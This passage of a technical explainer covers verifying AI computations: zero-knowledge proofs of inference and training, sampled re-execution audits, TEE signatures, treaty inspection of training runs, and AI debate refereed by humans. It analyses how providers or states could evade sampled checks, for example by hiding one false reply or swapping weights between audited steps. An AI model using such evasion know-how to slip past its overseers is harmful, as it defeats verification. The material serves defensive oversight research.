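Sable has no such masking. It encodes each group of about 8.4 million weights as twice as many numbers, any half of which are enough to calculate the rest. Each proof reveals a few hundred of these numbers, chosen at random. Solberg calculates that a client who kept about 19,000 proofs could recover every weight. At one request a second, collecting them would take a little over five hours. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

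Secret weights also make it harder to know what the commitment refers to. Anyone can download an open model's weights and recompute Sable's commitment, but users of a closed model learn only that their replies came from whichever model the provider committed to. An independent evaluator could test that model, require a proof with every answer, and publish the commitment with the results. Users who later checked their own replies against the same commitment would know they were getting the model the evaluator had tested.

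Even then, a valid proof does not show that the computation needed a large model, because a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute the same function as a much smaller one.

Zero knowledge only limits what the proof reveals. People can still learn from a model's replies, for example by training another model to imitate them. In zkLLM, the model's architecture is also public. Song points to a subtler leak. If an honest provider sometimes can't prove a reply because its floating-point model disagrees with the integer version, the failure reveals something about the hidden computation. Serving the integer model avoids these disagreements.

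### Proving training

A training step is harder to prove than a reply. The proof has to cover the model's run on the training data, the calculation of how each weight affected the error, and the update to the weights. The prover also has to show that each step starts from the weights the previous step produced.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) makes this easier by proving a kind of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, so the prover can reuse its commitment to the original weights in every step. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes 122 to 249 seconds on an 80 GB A100 GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours, plus three to nine minutes for the initial commitment.

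Xia and colleagues put the overhead for a seven-billion-parameter model much higher, at 5,000 times for inputs of 64 tokens and 11,100 times for 2,048. The higher ratio looks doubtful. Proving the 2,048-token step took 253 seconds, so the ratio implies that the ordinary step took only 23 milliseconds. Even at its peak speed, an A100 would need about 180 milliseconds for the arithmetic in a full step, so their baseline may have covered only part of the step. VeriLoRA's own estimate of about 1,000 is more plausible.

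A GPU may have too little memory to produce a proof. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 2,048 tokens, a VeriLoRA step ran out of memory on a 40 GB card but finished in 327 seconds on an 80 GB card. Proving a step for a seven-billion-parameter model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on one card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

A trainer can avoid proving every training step if a claim about the finished model is enough. Xia and colleagues describe zkLLMPoT, a 2026 system that proves how well a committed model performs on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model and a 512-token input, the parts of the computation it covers took 131 seconds to prove on one A100. The proving time is the same whether training took a thousand steps or a million. But the proof doesn't show which data the trainer used or how much computation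 went into the model, so it can't replace a proof of the training run when those facts are in dispute.

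## Choosing a design for expensive AI computations

An auditor can catch large-scale cheating by checking a small random sample of a provider's work. Suppose a provider has answered a million requests and 1,000 of the answers are false. The provider commits to all million answers, and only then does the auditor choose a random fraction *s* to check. The chance that the sample contains at least one false answer is

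1 − (1 − *s*)^1000.

The auditor can either re-run the sampled requests or ask the provider to prove them. The table uses FlashProve's overhead of 72 for the proofs:

| Fraction checked | Chance of catching one or more of 1,000 false answers | Added cost, re-execution | Added cost, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.5% | 99.3% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 99.996% | 1% | 72% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 7,200% |

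The provider must not be able to predict which requests the auditor will sample, or it would answer only those honestly. If the provider refuses to open a sampled answer, the auditor must count it as false. Users also need a Merkle proof that the commitment contains the answers they received, because a provider could send a user one answer and commit to another.

As with the student's genome results, a small sample will probably miss a single false answer. An auditor who checks 0.5% of the answers has a 0.5% chance of finding the false one, even if that answer approved a large payment. A penalty can make up for the low odds when the stakes are small. If the auditor catches a false answer with probability *P*, cheating loses money on average when the penalty exceeds (1 − *P*)/*P* times the gain, which is 199 times for *P* = 0.5%. A $2 deposit would deter a provider that could save one cent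 by cheating, but a provider that could gain $1 million would need to deposit more than $199 million.

### Proving a sample of a training run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a similar method for training. The trainer commits to the whole run as it happens, but proves only the parts that an auditor chooses:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the initial weights and a description of one training step.
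2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that it followed the description.
3. During training, the GPUs hash six sets of values in every layer at every step. Devices called taps, attached to the network cables, hash the data that passes between servers.
4. Once the trainer can no longer change these hashes, the auditor picks a step and some random values within it. The trainer reloads the stored weights and runs the step again.
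5. A zkVM proves that the values match the earlier hashes and that each sampled result follows from its inputs.

The taps tie the commitments to physical machines. Without them, a trainer could commit to one run and carry out another. The taps can't capture the data that GPUs exchange within a single server.

The auditor sees only a hash of the training step's description. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of training do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public verification procedure encodes it.

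The zkVM would use special circuits that reproduce the GPU's floating-point rounding, so the trainer wouldn't have to convert the model to integers. But this rules out Freivalds' check, which would need much less computation. Freivalds' check does different arithmetic to verify a product, so its rounding would differ and it would reject correct results. Instead, for most matrix products, the auditor checks a sample of 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. But if only one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor misses the error 63% of the time.

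Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the cost of proofs for a $100 million training run of 100,000 steps on a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. With 1,024 GPUs, proving one operation takes about 20 seconds and costs $12, and proving a full step takes about seven hours and costs $14,000. They suggest 10,610 challenges, only ten of which cover a full step. These would cost $326,000 in total, about a third of a percent of the training budget. At the same prices, proving every step would cost $1.4 billion.

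The trainer also has to pay for repeatable arithmetic and hashing, which together would add an estimated 2 to 10% to the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured only the cost of repeatability, which is the larger part, and they used a much smaller model. The estimate includes 0.5 to 1.5% for hashing. This assumes better software than their current method, which they say adds 1.6 to 3.3%. Nobody has measured the total on a large run.

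The method has the same weakness against a single false step because the auditor tests only some steps. Suppose a trainer replaces the model with secretly trained weights between two steps and follows the rules before and after. With 10,610 challenges spread at random over 100,000 steps, the auditor has only about a 10% chance of checking any given step, and most of those challenges test a single operation that might not reveal the switch.

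A limit on the total computation is easier to enforce, because a trainer who exceeds it leaves evidence at many steps. A trainer who uses twice the declared data has to take about half the batches from outside the committed dataset. Seven random checks of the inputs find such a batch with probability 1 − 2^-7, or 99.2%. Extra steps also produce extra rounds of network traffic, which the taps count. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking a compute limit in these ways costs $15,000 to $25,000.

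Auditors may also want proof of another property of the run, such as compliance with a privacy rule. Xia and colleagues describe proofs that, at every step, the trainer limited the influence of each training example and added the promised amount of noise.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and that specially designed chips would take six to ten years. Thirteen research and engineering problems remain. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight affected the error, in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Nobody has done this for a full language model. The team aims to do it first for a model with a million parameters, and would have to redesign the protocol if that failed. The initial design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning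 and training across several data centres, all of which are now common at the largest developers.

Faulty hardware could make honest trainers fail a challenge. Chips in large data centres produce a wrong value without reporting an error about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. A run of ten million GPU-hours would contain about 100 to 1,000 such errors, and an auditor who found one would need a way to tell it from cheating.

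### Checking one path through the model

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme with a weaker guarantee but much faster proofs. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance and, for each request, to every value the model computes. The verifier then picks one output value at random and asks for the values and weights used to compute it. For example, if the output is 7 and the inputs are 2 and 3, with weights 2 and 1, the verifier confirms that 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. It then picks one of the two inputs at random, checks it the same way, and repeats this until it reaches the user's request.

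Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking isolated values. But the related models they compared differed mostly in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass. A path always goes through the later layers and ends at the user's request, which the provider can't change.

On a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof on the same computer, about 67,000 times as long. With the commitment method, the verifier needs 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM, but it has to download about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB. The commitment method's proof also reveals some of the weights.

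The method is meant to catch a provider that runs a substantially different model. It could distinguish the original Llama model from a version fine-tuned for chat. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge values that would fit the promised model's weights, and none of the roughly 3.5 million paths they tested came close to passing.

A provider that changes only a few values is much harder to catch. In a layer with 4,096 values, a random path goes through a given one with probability 1/4,096, so finding a single false value with 99% probability would take about 18,900 independent paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave open whether their approach can protect language models against a provider that can choose any false output and any false values. For now, the approach suits routine audits, where a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model would face many checks.

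### Combining hardware signatures with random proofs

*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes three kinds of checks for AI replies. An NVIDIA H100 GPU running as a trusted execution environment signs each reply, so a user can act on it after about half a second. Anyone who gets a different reply can start a dispute, which narrows the disagreement to a layer of the model and then to one operation. A random draw also decides when the provider must supply a validity proof.

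The paper estimates a cost of seven cents per reply, including five cents for publishing data on Ethereum. All its performance results, including those for the GPUs, come from simulations. It assumes that the secure mode slows the GPU by 15 to 20%.

The random proofs cover fewer replies than the suggested rate of 1% implies. The draw selects 1% of the batches, and the provider proves only one reply from each selected batch. With 100 replies in a batch, the chance of having to prove any particular reply is one in 10,000. In the earlier example of a million answers, these proofs would catch the provider only 9.5% of the time. Proving 1% of all replies would be too slow to match the reported average wait of 0.8 seconds. A proof takes more than 1,200 seconds in the simulation, so a 1% chance of waiting for one would add more than 12 seconds to the average.

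Most of the protection therefore comes from the hardware and from people who re-run replies. But Chan and colleagues also suggest requiring proofs more often when more is at stake, with none for a one-cent question and one for every $1,000 automated trade. This addresses the main weakness of sampling, which is that a provider could hide one high-stakes false reply among thousands of low-stakes ones.

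### Verifying an agreement between states

States that agree to limit AI development would need to check each other's training runs, but none would want to reveal its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this problem into parts. Inspectors need to know whether a state's declared training runs happened as described, whether those runs followed the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether the state has hidden data centres.

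Checking a declared computation, by either re-execution or proof, solves only part of the problem, because even a perfect proof of one training run can't reveal another run in a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent sources of evidence: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They point out that large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI, for example, listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff.

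Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute to Baker and colleagues an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Their own figure of 2 to 10% is so much lower mainly because their auditor checks only a sample of the computation rather than all of it. Another reason is that the GPU computes all the values outside the zkVM, which then uses purpose-built circuits to check only the sampled results.

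Cankaya prefers re-execution in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this design, taps hash the traffic in and out of the host state's AI servers and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspecting state later picks random hashes, and the host state brings the matching data into an isolated facility at its own data centre, where each state has its own trusted computers. Both sets of computers re-run the selected work and compare their findings, and only the agreed result leaves the facility.

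Under this arrangement, neither state has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya doubts that rival states could build a complex chip that both would trust, since nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades without getting beyond extremely simple ones. Both states have to trust the optical splitters that copy the outgoing signals, but these contain no digital logic and are much easier to inspect. Cankaya's second choice is validity proofs, which could replace the isolated facility if they mature enough. He wants a system that states could install within weeks or months using existing equipment, so a proof system that needs three more years of development would come too late.

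Cankaya also argues that random sampling is enough, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to keep its cheating secret. Such a state must avoid detection every time, whereas an openly hostile attacker can try again after a failure. Sampling works only if the other side can distinguish cheating from accidental errors, since a software bug or a cosmic ray could also cause a mismatched hash. A state that treated every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, so Cankaya wants the states to test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate them.

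Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would first use the evidence to enforce a limit on total training computation. Cankaya thinks such totals are too coarse for rules about how states use AI, since a state could run an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a secret influence campaign. His taps therefore record enough to identify each run of a model.

### Choosing by case

Whether to use re-execution or proofs depends on whether anyone can undo the action, whether checkers may see the weights, whether independent checkers exist, and whether strangers have to accept the result. The answers lead to different designs in three common cases:

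| | Paid API call | Training run under a treaty | Irreversible automated payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Usually, with a refund | No, but the run takes months | No |
| May checkers see the weights? | Yes for open models | Only in a secure facility | Often not |
| Are there independent checkers? | Yes for open models | Yes, the other state | Perhaps not in time |
| Must strangers accept the result? | Rarely | Perhaps other member states | Yes, whoever holds the money |
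| Best choice | Re-run a sample | Re-run a sample in the facility | Validity proof before paying |

A customer who pays for API calls to a large model wants to know that the provider isn't regularly using a smaller one. Most answers would do little harm if false, and the provider can refund the price. An auditor who re-runs 0.5% of the answers finds a false one, on average, after the provider has given about 200 false answers. The provider has to record the settings needed to repeat each run, or the auditor has to allow a margin for rounding.

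A provider that won't show its weights to an auditor can instead prove a sample of its answers. Proving 0.1% of them at FlashProve's overhead adds 7.2% to the cost and exposes a persistent cheat after about 1,000 false answers on average. A customer who cares about one particular answer could pay about 0.8 cents to have it proved as part of a batch. Both options are limited to short requests for now, because FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. For a long session with an AI agent, re-execution is more practical.

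For a training run under a treaty, sampled re-execution is the better choice today. Nobody can reliably undo the training of a dangerous model once copies of its weights exist, but a large run takes months, so inspectors can test early steps while later ones are still in progress. The other state has the skill and motive to check, and it can do so in an isolated facility without taking the weights home. The details of sampled re-execution are unsettled, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still lists which optimistic methods suit training as an open question.

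States should keep their records in a form that better methods could check later. Storing the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model after each of 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. Saving them every 100 steps would reduce this to 810 terabytes, but inspectors would then have to re-run up to 100 steps to reach the one they wanted. Validity proofs would be most useful for convincing countries that have no computers in the facility. Those countries would still have to trust the taps, because a proof can't show that the committed run was the only one on the machines.

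Suppose an insurer pays claims automatically when an AI model answers "yes". If the payment can wait, the cheapest solution is to hold the money during a challenge window, as long as someone who can re-run the model is watching. If the payment has to go out immediately and can't be recovered, random sampling gives almost no protection against one expensive false answer, so the insurer should require a validity proof before it pays.

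FlashProve fits this task fairly well. It proves one output token by default, and "yes" is usually a single token. At the H100 price used earlier, proving one request costs about five cents, which is negligible for a $1,000 payment. Proving and checking together take less than 90 seconds.

A smart contract would have more trouble, because publishing an 18.78 MB proof at 16 gas a byte would take about 300 million gas, or five full Ethereum blocks. The provider would first have to shorten the proof by recursion. For very large payments, the insurer could also require a signature from a trusted execution environment, so that a thief would have to defeat both the proof and the signature check. Neither check stops a customer who fools the model with a forged invoice, because the model did answer "yes".

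### Tasks that people have to judge

For many questions about AI work, such as whether a summary is fair or a research plan is safe, no program computes the right answer. People can still use the structure of a fraud proof, with two AI systems as the parties and a person as the referee. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked out a theory of this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023).

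Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 interviews with patients and reports that most of them preferred a new treatment. A person could judge any one interview but has no time to read them all. The first system lists its judgment of each interview and a running total. A second system looks for mistakes and points to the judgment or addition it disputes. The person then reads that one interview or checks that one sum.

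Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as a step that a computation can call many times, though a person has to answer only a few of those calls during a debate. In their protocols, an honest system can win with work that grows only polynomially with the length of the original task, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. Earlier theories of debate could require an honest system to do exponentially more work.

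People are less consistent than processors, since two readers may disagree about an interview and one reader may change their mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore also model judgements as probabilities, and require that small changes in these probabilities have only a limited effect on the final answer. A few ambiguous interviews make no difference if 800 of the 1,000 patients preferred the treatment, but if the count is 501 to 499, the result depends on how someone reads those few, and a debate can't settle it reliably.

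The second system also has to be able to find the mistake. A challenger on a rollup can find it by running the program, but an AI system may detect that a long argument is wrong without being able to locate the error. If both systems miss the same kind of mistake, neither objects, and the person accepts a false answer, just as an optimistic rollup accepts a false result when nobody checks it.

A validity proof can't replace the person, because it requires an exact definition of a correct answer. A company could prove that a particular model rated the summary as fair, since running that model is a computation. But to prove that the summary is fair, someone would first have to write a program that always judges fairness correctly.
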